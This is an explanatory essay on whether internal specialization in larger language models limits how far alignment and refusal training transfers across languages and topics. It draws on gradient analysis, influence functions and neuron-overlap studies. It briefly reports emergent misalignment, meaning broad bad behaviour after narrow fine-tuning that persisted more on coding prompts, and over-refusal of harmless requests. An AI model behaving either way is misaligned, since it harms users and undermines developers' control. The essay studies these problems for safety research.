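# Does specialization inside larger AI models limit how far alignment training generalizes?

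## The question and the background it needs

Developers use alignment training to make a language model behave as they intend after it has learned to predict text. For example, the model learns to follow instructions and to turn down requests for help with a crime. People will use the model in many contexts, such as different languages, subjects and types of task, but developers can train it directly in only a few of them. For the rest, they rely on generalization, which means that behaviour learned in one context also appears in others. One worry is that alignment training generalizes less well as models grow, because a larger model may divide its work among more specialized internal parts.

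### InstructGPT and the languages it was barely taught

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early case of such generalization in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the AI company OpenAI trained to do what users ask. A language classifier labelled about 96% of the training instructions as English, and the team thought the true figure was 99% or higher, allowing for classifier errors. The rest were in more than 20 other languages. Code also made up a tiny minority of the data.

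Yet the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a few more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When they showed both models a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 gave a set of multiple-choice options and InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation.

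The evidence for this well-known result is thin. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, did not measure how often it occurred, and noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, so the training changed how the model used its existing abilities rather than teaching it French or programming. The puzzle is why a habit trained in English also appeared in French.

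The paper's first author, Long Ouyang, wasn't sure. He suspected that the variety of customers' uses was responsible, according to a write-up of a talk by the data-labelling company Scale AI (2022), which also notes that none of the people who labelled the data were programmers. A comparison in the paper gives his guess some support. The team also trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of standard language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because the two collections are narrow. They consist largely of classification and question answering, which together made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. But InstructGPT was also trained on customers'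 prompts and by a different method, so diversity is only one possible reason for the result, and the comparison didn't test other languages.

InstructGPT also failed in places where a person might not expect it to. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers suspected this happened because few of their training prompts contained false premises. Instruction-following had therefore generalized from English to French, even though the model still mishandled a silly question in English. How similar two tasks seem to a person is a poor guide to how far training will generalize.

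The InstructGPT study also doesn't establish how model size affects generalization. The team trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but took its examples of generalization from the largest, and called for research on how generalization changes as capabilities increase. The subject is still open, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists the basic science of generalization among the current aims of the group at the AI company Anthropic that studies the inner workings of models.

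### Why alignment data cover so little

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nearly all of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. But pretraining doesn't make the model good at answering people, because a plausible continuation of one request may well be another request, which is roughly what GPT-3 produced for the frog request.

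Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. For InstructGPT it began with demonstrations: labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine candidate answers to each of 33,000 prompts. From these rankings a separate reward model learned to give each answer a score, *r*. For a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, its training minimizes

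loss = −log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when A scores well above B and large when the order is wrong.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained version kept the model from exploiting quirks in the scoring. Human judgement enters this step only through the reward model, which must itself generalize to answers that no labeler has ranked.

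All this took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Human labour was scarcer than computing. About 40 contractors, most of them English speakers, did the labelling, and the researchers generally told them to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. The prompts came mainly from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and nearly half of them asked for a piece of text such as a story. Ouyang and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have humans supervise a model on every task it performs. These figures are from 2022, but the constraint is general, because somebody or something has to judge the answers in every context that training covers directly.

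InstructGPT is also limited as evidence about safety training, the part of alignment training that aims to prevent harm. During training, its labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, and the behavior that generalized was following instructions. Safety training often has to teach a model to refuse instead, and refusal may not generalize as well.

### The parts of a transformer

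GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads and feed-forward neurons add to the vector, and the model computes its prediction from the final vector.

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, the right verb ending depends on a subject that appeared earlier in the text. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in the subject pronoun. They inserted a single head's output from one run into the other and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first run's verb form. Repeating this for each head shows which ones the model depends on to make the verb agree with its subject. Connected parts that together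 carry out one computation, as these heads do, are called a circuit. The heads that mattered overlapped substantially across 24 languages that mark person and number on the verb.

The feed-forward neurons hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write the output of a feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons, which in slightly simplified notation is

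FFN(**x**) = Σᵢ σ(**a**ᵢ · **x**) **b**ᵢ.

Here **x** is the incoming vector. Neuron *i* compares it with its input weights **a**ᵢ, and the function σ (not the σ in the reward model's loss) turns the result into a number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights **b**ᵢ by this activation and adds the result to the total, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing.

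Researchers call a pattern of activation a feature if it stands for one recognizable property of the input or of the planned output. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small artificial networks to show how this mismatch can arise. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for many more that are nearly so. A network that assigns features to nearly perpendicular directions can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, with slight interference between them. This is called superposition, and it leaves individual neurons responding to mixtures of features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts the number of features in large models at hundreds of millions or more, too many to give each its own neuron without a much larger network.

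Researchers dispute how far real language models work this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* itself warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A year later Anthropic (2023) still held that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to learned features, which a second model extracts from the first. In 2026 some researchers began to favor neurons again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as learned features do. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and argued that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main function, counting positive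 and negative activations separately. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also treats neurons as sparse units that a short description can capture.

The dispute affects any attempt to measure specialization, the degree to which different contexts depend on different internal parts of a model. If most neurons have one job, the neurons that two contexts share probably do the same work in both, but if neurons carry arbitrary mixtures, the contexts can share neurons and have nothing meaningful in common. Even a neuron with one job can serve unrelated contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four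 Gospels.

### The worry in three links

Transfer is a change of behaviour in one context that training in another has caused. To compare models, it helps to divide the change in the untrained context by the change in the trained one, which gives the transfer ratio. Suppose safety training in English raised a model's refusals of dangerous requests by 40 percentage points in English and by 30 in Thai. The ratio would be 0.75. With scale meaning the number of parameters, the argument runs:

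1. Larger models are more specialized.
2. Specialization reduces transfer.
3. Therefore the same alignment training covers a smaller share of contexts in a larger model.

"Covers" here means that the transfer ratio is high enough for the purpose at hand.

Cammarata's essay offers an intuition for why specialization might grow with scale. In image-recognition networks spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, a small network would have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. By analogy, a small language model might have a general detector for dangerous requests, and a large one might have separate detectors for chemistry and hacking. This is a large extrapolation from image recognition to language models. Zhang and colleagues found that groups of neurons specialized by function form in language models during ordinary pretraining, but they did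 not test whether larger models have more of these groups.

Specialization could limit transfer because a training update mostly changes the parts of the model that were active on the training examples, so behaviour in a context that relies on other parts should stay much the same. Gidi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to languages, where alignment methods may carry over if the circuitry is shared but may fail to if it is separate. Training does sometimes miss a context. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested whether later training to be helpful, honest and harmless would remove it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At every stage of this corrective training, the model misbehaved more on prompts related to coding than on other prompts. Separate internal parts would explain this result, but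 so would other things, such as a learned association between code and bad behaviour.

The conclusion also needs two premises missing from the list. One is that the training stays the same, though developers may well use more, and more varied, data for a larger model. The other is that nothing else about scale increases transfer.

### The rival expectation

On the rival view, larger models form more abstract representations that many contexts share. A small model may have to handle requests in English and requests in French as separate surface patterns. A larger one can represent what they have in common once, with language-specific parts translating into and out of that shared representation. Training that changes how the model responds to the shared representation then affects every language that feeds into it. InstructGPT behaves roughly as this view would predict, and the agreement circuits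 that Gidi and colleagues traced are a small example of such sharing.

Reasoning about capacity doesn't settle which of the two views is right. A small model might have so few neurons that it must reuse the same parts everywhere, or too few to form the abstractions that make reuse possible. Both views could also be true of the same network, if the parts that recognize inputs are more specialized and the parts that determine the response are more shared. How far alignment training generalizes would then depend on which parts it changes.

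### What would count against each claim

The first claim to test is that larger models are more specialized. A fair test needs models from one family that differ in little besides size. Researchers would disable internal parts of each model to see which ones different contexts depend on, then measure the overlap between pairs of contexts. If the overlap stayed the same or grew with size, the claim would fail. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but this doesn't show that different contexts depend on different neurons, since two contexts that each need a fifth of the neurons may need the same fifth.

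Specialization could vary without affecting transfer. Evidence for this would be pairs of contexts that use mostly different parts of a single model but still have a high transfer ratio. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) comes close to testing this. It measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the average for the training prompts, and finds that misalignment weakens with distance. If distance had made no difference, the link between specialization and transfer would have looked doubtful. But distance is only a proxy for the use of different parts, since the same neurons can produce very different activations.

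The conclusion about coverage can be tested most directly, by giving models of several sizes the same alignment training and comparing their transfer ratios. If the ratios hold steady or rise with size, that would refute the conclusion, even if larger models proved more specialized. Falling ratios would support it but wouldn't show that specialization was the cause. The comparison should also account for how each model behaved before the training. A model that already refuses nearly every dangerous request in English can change little there, and dividing by such a small change can make the ratio unreliable.

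It would be evidence against the rival hypothesis if larger models represented the same request in two languages less similarly than small models do, or if the representations became more similar with size but the transfer ratio did not rise too.

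## How training in one context changes behaviour in another

Training in one context can change a model's behaviour in another only through parameters that both contexts depend on. A little calculus gives a rough estimate of how large the change will be and whether it will help. The simplest form of the result supports the worry that specialization limits generalization, but it also shows how a model with very specialized parts could still generalize well.

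### The first-order rule

Suppose a developer trains a model on context A, and let **g** be the gradient of the loss on A. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To reduce the loss, a training step changes parameter *i* by −η*g*ᵢ, where η is a small positive number called the step size.

Let **h** be the gradient of the loss on another context, B. Moving parameter *i* by −η*g*ᵢ changes the loss on B by about −η*g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, and adding this up over all the parameters gives

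change in loss on B ≈ −η Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ = −η **g** · **h**.

This is a first-order rule because it leaves out terms in η² and higher powers, which are tiny when the step is small. The change on context A itself is about −η **g** · **g**, so the transfer ratio for a small step is (**g** · **h**) / (**g** · **g**).

If the two contexts depend on entirely different parameters, every product in the sum is zero and training on A has no effect on B. Neurons that only one context activates come close to this, because the gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation. If a neuron stays at zero throughout the English training, the gradient for its output weights is also zero.

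However, shared parameters don't guarantee that training on A helps with B. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive inner product of their gradients, and interference as a negative one. When two examples interfere, learning one makes the model worse at the other. Sharing more weights raises the potential for both transfer and interference.

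Complete separation between contexts is unlikely in a transformer because they all share the final readout, which turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. This is true even in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) analyses how a single training step in one context affects another inside a language model, and treats the readout separately from the rest of the network.

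Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by applying the rule to several saved versions of a model and adding up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected versions may make the estimate less accurate. The rule also misses the effect of training sequence. To first order, training on A and then B has the same effect on a third context as training on B and then A, because the two contributions add up. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) studies the difference between the two sequences, which comes entirely from the terms that the rule leaves out.

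Some evidence suggests the rule remains useful over longer training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites earlier work on language models in which the relative influence of one input on others stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes similar stability in a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits.

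Gradients may also predict transfer better than apparent similarity does. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), the similarity of two tasks' gradients correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of training on both together. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found that the similarity in meaning between fine-tuning data and test tasks barely correlated (0.11) with how much the training helped. The comparison is loose because the gradient study was about molecules, not language.

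### A worked example

Suppose a model's refusal score, meaning the log-odds that it turns down a dangerous request, depends on three weights. Requests in both languages use the first weight, only English requests use the second, and only Swahili requests use the third. The gradients of the score are

English: (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Swahili: (0.6, 0, 0.8).

Each gradient has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Training here raises a score instead of lowering a loss, so the minus sign in the rule disappears.

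The smallest update that raises the English score by 5 points lies along the English gradient and equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). It raises the English score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The Swahili score rises only through the shared weight, by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the transfer ratio is 1.8 / 5 = 0.36.

In a more specialized model, the shared entry might be only 0.2 in both languages, with the private entries raised to about 0.98 so that each gradient still has length 1. The smallest update that raises the English score by 5 is now about (1, 4.9, 0). This raises the Swahili score by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the ratio of the Swahili gain to the English gain is 0.04. The shared entry is a third of what it was, but the transfer is only a ninth of what it was, because the English training moves the shared weight less and each unit of movement also raises the Swahili score less.

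Refusal rates can look quite different from scores. If a model initially refuses 8% of dangerous requests in each language, the update raises the English rate to 92%. The Swahili rate rises to 33% in the less specialized model and 9% in the more specialized one. The score gain of 1.8 that took Swahili from 8% to 33% would have taken it from 50% to 86%. A ratio calculated from refusal rates therefore depends on where each language starts, as well as on how much the languages share.

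With a low ratio, the model needs more English training to make the same gain in Swahili. For the Swahili score to rise by 5, the English score would have to rise by about 14 in the less specialized model and by 125 in the more specialized one. Training is unlikely to get that far, because the gradient shrinks as the model comes to refuse nearly every English example.

### Separate detectors, one decision

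The same numbers can describe a model whose skills are completely specialized. Suppose one part detects dangerous requests in English, another detects them in Swahili, and the two have no weights in common. Each sends a signal to a single component that decides whether to refuse. If the signals have strengths *e* and *s*, and the deciding component multiplies them by a weight *v*, the refusal scores are

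English: *v* × *e*

Swahili: *v* × *s*.

With *e* = *s* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.8, the gradients with respect to (*v*, *e*, *s*) are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), as before. The detectors are entirely separate, but English training also changes *v*, so the transfer ratio for a small update is again 0.36.

The ratio could be much higher. If the developer froze the detectors and trained only *v*, both scores would rise equally and the ratio would be 1. If everything is trainable and the two signals are equally strong, the ratio is *e*²/(*e*² + *v*²), which is close to 1 when the signals are strong compared with *v*. So if a model has already learned to recognize dangerous requests well during pretraining, safety training may mostly change the shared decision, which would affect every context that feeds into it.

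This doesn't work for a context that feeds in weakly. If the Swahili signal were 0.1 and the other numbers stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 0.06, and with no signal there would be no transfer. How far alignment training generalizes therefore depends on where a model's skills feed in and which parts the training changes, as well as on how specialized those skills are.

Language models might have such a component. It could be a refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers in the model's activations, or it could be whatever determines how the reply begins. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the gradient rule to refusal training and considers only the first token of the reply, citing earlier evidence that this token largely determines whether the model refuses. Questions about chemistry and hacking can both lead to an opening such as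 "I can't", so refusal training on one topic could easily make that opening more likely on the other. There is less overlap with a refusal in Swahili because it starts with different tokens.

A shared decision can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* aims to reduce this problem. If the harmless requests also send a signal to the deciding component, training will spread refusal to them too.

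### Interference in larger models

The argument so far leaves open whether larger models share less. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. Its aim was to explain why large models learn some tasks that small ones miss even with unlimited data.

They began with a simple network that had to learn 32 regression tasks at once. It compresses each input into *N* numbers, where *N* is the network's width, and makes its predictions for every task from those numbers. Each task has its own features, some of which account for more of the right answer than others. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of a given width keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, where

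utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

For example, suppose there are two tasks, a common one that makes up 85% of the data and a rare one that makes up 15%, each with features of strength 1, 0.25 and 0.11. The utilities are 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare one. A network of width two keeps two features of the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network of width three also has room for the rare task's strongest feature. When the team trained networks of different widths on the 32 tasks, the results matched the predicted order, and training for up to ten times longer didn't help.

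Width also affected how well a network retained a rare task. In one experiment, the researchers withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, then inserted a batch with enough examples to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it once training on the common tasks resumed. Wide networks retained more and built on it with the next batch. They forgot less because they had already learned the common tasks almost completely, so the gradients from those tasks were small and overwrote little of what the network had learned about the rare one.

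The team then trained language models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed two artificial tasks into the text at controlled rates. Each task assigned hidden numbers to 100 random tokens. In one task the model had to compare two of these numbers, and in the other it had to add them, with sums wrapping back to zero after 99. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also did well on pairs of tokens left out of the training data.

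For three of the models, Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient for the comparison task, using the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. The cosine between the two gradients (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero, ± 0.02, in the 1-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign of less interference in larger models.

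The gradient measurement is weaker evidence than the learning results. By the first-order rule, a positive cosine means that ordinary text helped with the comparison task on average, although the researchers attribute the overlap to random collisions. Some of the drop in cosine from 0.09 to 0.02 could also occur because random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. A first-layer neuron takes in 192 numbers in the 20-million model and 2,048 in the 1-billion model. If the team compared the same number of neurons in each model, this difference alone would shrink chance overlaps to about a third of their size, which would account for most of the drop.

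A more basic limitation is that these experiments use unrelated tasks. In the simple network, no two tasks share features, so learning one cannot help with another at any width. Huang and colleagues also chose the artificial tasks for OLMo to be unlike ordinary text. But alignment training has to transfer between related contexts, such as refusing in English and refusing in Swahili.

Larger models could treat related and unrelated contexts differently. Suppose that in a small model, the gradient for refusing in English has a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient for refusing in Swahili and −0.3 with the one for writing poetry. In a larger model, the cosine with poetry might go to zero, which would end the interference, while the cosine with Swahili might rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.1. Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with either. Riemer and colleagues designed a training method to encourage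 the better outcome by having a network share weights where gradients agree and separate them where they conflict. It learned a series of tasks better than the methods they compared it with. Ordinary pretraining doesn't explicitly reward this, so it is unclear whether scale alone would have the same effect.

Better retention might make transfer less necessary. If a larger model can learn a rare task from scattered examples, a small amount of safety data in Swahili might directly teach it to refuse harmful requests in Swahili.

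### Tracing influence across model sizes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines how training on one text affects related responses. It compares models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers searched for the pretraining texts that most increased the likelihood of a given response.

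The direct way to measure a text's effect would be to add another copy to the training data, train the model again and see how much more likely the response becomes. That is far too expensive to do for millions of texts. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence = −∇*f* · **H**⁻¹∇*L*,

where ∇*f* is the gradient of the response's log-probability and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on the training text. **H**, called the Hessian, describes how the slope of the overall training loss changes as the parameters move. Without **H**⁻¹, this would be the inner product from the first-order rule. Including it accounts for the rest of the training data. It shrinks a change that would sharply raise the loss on other texts, because training on those texts would push back, and it allows larger changes in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The Hessian of a large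 model is too big to compute, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it, and they included only the feed-forward layers.

In the smallest model, the most influential texts often shared little with the response except a few words. For a maths problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, one influential text for the 810-million-parameter model came from a lawsuit about the clips that secured an elevator. For the 52-billion-parameter model, one was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of girls. But for simple factual questions, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's influential texts often contained the answer.

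The researchers also tested influence across languages. For each model, they found the ten English texts that most influenced each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. The rival view predicts this, although two queries is a very small sample. The texts chosen for the smallest model also tended to be ones that shared English words with the query, which could hardly have affected a Korean version, so the result partly reflects the trend towards abstraction already described.

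When the team counted only influence through the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts were related to the query by theme. For the lower and upper layers, they tended to share wording with the query. This would fit a model with specialized parts near the input and output and more general processing in between.

Even the largest models failed to make a generalization that would seem trivial to a person. A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

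### Checks on the influence results

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that influence functions are a poor match for real retraining. The functions approximate how a finished model would respond to a slight change in its training objective while staying close to its current parameters, so they would miss larger changes such as the formation of a new circuit. The researchers also studied only the effects of pretraining data. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the work, lists fine-tuning as a next step because alignment methods depend on it.

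Later tests of the method have had mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that it performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this partly to the approximation of the Hessian, but also pointed out that a change in parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining small models without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern. They identified test cases that a model could get right only if it had seen those sentences, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences as influential. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten most influential texts contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". The figure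 was at most 35% for facts and 30% for words like "himself", although for these words it was significantly higher in models trained on less text. A simple keyword search found the texts with these words perfectly. Many of the top-ranked texts without the pattern were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Influence functions therefore detect some real influence, but individual results are unreliable, and the models in this test were too small to confirm the trend that Grosse and colleagues saw.

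*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approximation to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document that influenced the answer to one maths question tended to have a similar influence on other questions of the same type, whereas different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. As a check, the team retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on a fine-tuning set without the most influential documents, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones. Refusing dangerous requests seems more like applying a method than recalling a fact, which would favour transfer, but the study didn't test refusals or find transfer between different types of maths problem.

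Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured the loss on six tests. Datasets that worked well for small models generally worked well for large ones, although the match was weaker on two question-answering tests, especially for the smallest models. This suggests that the effects of training data don't change completely with size, at least over this range. But the researchers measured correlations, which don't reflect the size of an effect. If changes in the data had half as much effect on an untrained context in the larger model, the correlation could still be perfect while the transfer ratio fell by half.

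Tests of knowledge and skills in several languages mostly support the trend towards more transfer in larger models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) cites earlier findings that mathematical ability carries over between languages more efficiently in larger models. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models were better at transferring factual knowledge, though with diminishing gains. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found instead that larger models were more accurate but less consistent across languages, and that knowledge learned in other languages remained inaccessible in Yoruba even as the models improved.

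A model that transfers more knowledge between contexts is not necessarily safer. If a larger model can use its knowledge of chemistry in Yoruba but its training to refuse carries over less well, it could be more dangerous in Yoruba than a smaller model that lacks the knowledge.

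## Whether separate skills use separate neurons as models grow

The worry about larger models starts with the claim that they are more specialized. Zhang and colleagues found groups of specialized neurons in 2023 but did not test that claim. In 2026 other researchers traced the neurons behind dozens of tasks in large models, and counted selective neurons in models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. In large models, the neurons that matter most for grammar are mostly different from those that matter most for arithmetic. There is much less evidence that this separation keeps growing with size once a model can do both.

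### Finding the neurons behind a task

The direct way to learn whether a task depends on a neuron is to change the neuron's activation and see whether the answer changes. Doing this one neuron at a time takes too long in a model with more than a million of them. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the effect of every neuron at once. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it in five steps:

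1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
3. Compute the gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" rises as the neuron's activation rises.
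4. Multiply the two: attribution = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient.
5. Add up the attributions over all the pairs for the task, typically about a thousand, and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and its gradient is 0.04, meaning each unit of activation adds 0.04 to the preference for "are". Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.04 = 0.06. Another neuron might respond to plural nouns just as strongly but have no effect on the verb. Its gradient is zero, so its attribution is zero.

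To compare two tasks, the team divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has 2,000 neurons and the lists share 457, together they contain 3,543 different neurons and the overlap is 12.9%.

Attribution patching is a first-order estimate, like the gradient rule for training, so it can be wrong when a change is large. Han and colleagues therefore checked it by ablation, disabling parts of a model to see what stops working. They interfered with the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, while the model worked out 86 + 15, they could give the neurons that mattered most for sums written out in words the activations they would have had for 86 + 16. If the model then got the sum wrong, the two tasks depended on some of the same neurons.

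### Four kinds of skill

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested reasoning about people. The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, and all had been trained to follow instructions.

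The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. Ablating neurons from another task in the same domain lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points, while ablating neurons from a task in a different domain lowered it by 2.5 points. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps nearly recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

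The team also asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made mistakes in grammar and word forms. When they switched off its physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

The averages combine domains with very different results. About two-thirds of the same-domain pairs are pairs of formal reasoning tasks, many of them closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Ablation reduced performance by 32 points within formal reasoning, 20 within language, 16 within physical reasoning and 8 within social reasoning. The effect within social reasoning was not significantly different from the cross-domain effect.

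Some of the overlap could also come from similar prompts rather than shared skills. The prompts for tasks about people mention people, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39, half the score for clustering by neurons. Being in the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the effect was only about a third as large when they controlled for sentence meaning as when they controlled for word counts. The content of the prompts therefore probably accounts for part of the pattern.

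A bigger issue for alignment training is that the separation is strongest among the few neurons at the top of each list. When the team kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Longer lists overlap more by chance, which explains some of this, but ablation showed the same pattern. In a 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 0.1% lowered scores by 18 points within domains and 2 across them, while ablating the top 5% lowered scores by 43 points within domains and 17 across them. Training updates aren't limited to the top 0.1%, and by the gradient rule, every weight with a nonzero gradient in both contexts can contribute to transfer.

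Attribution patching also misses neurons that respond equally to both prompts in a pair. A neuron that is equally active on every addition problem gets no attribution because its activation difference is zero. Training on addition could still change its output weights, because their gradient depends on the activation itself. Han and colleagues also did not apply the method to attention heads. Training on two tasks could therefore change many of the same weights even if the method finds little overlap between their neurons.

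### Comparing the six models

If specialization grows with size, the largest of the six models should show the sharpest separation. The supplement to Han and colleagues' paper gives the figures for each model. In the table, a ratio of 4 means the effect within domains was four times the effect across them.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap ratio | Ablation ratio |
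|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 13.9% | 2.3% | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 14.2% | 3.5% | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large | 123 | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 | 8.5 |

The separation between skills shows no trend with model size. It is sharpest in OLMo-2, one of the smaller models. The two Qwen2.5 models give the best comparison because they come from the same generation of one family. The larger one has more than twice as many parameters, but its overlap ratio is only a little lower and its ablation ratio is almost the same. Both ratios are higher in Mistral Large than in Mistral Small, but Mistral released Small six months after Large, so the two probably differ in more than size.

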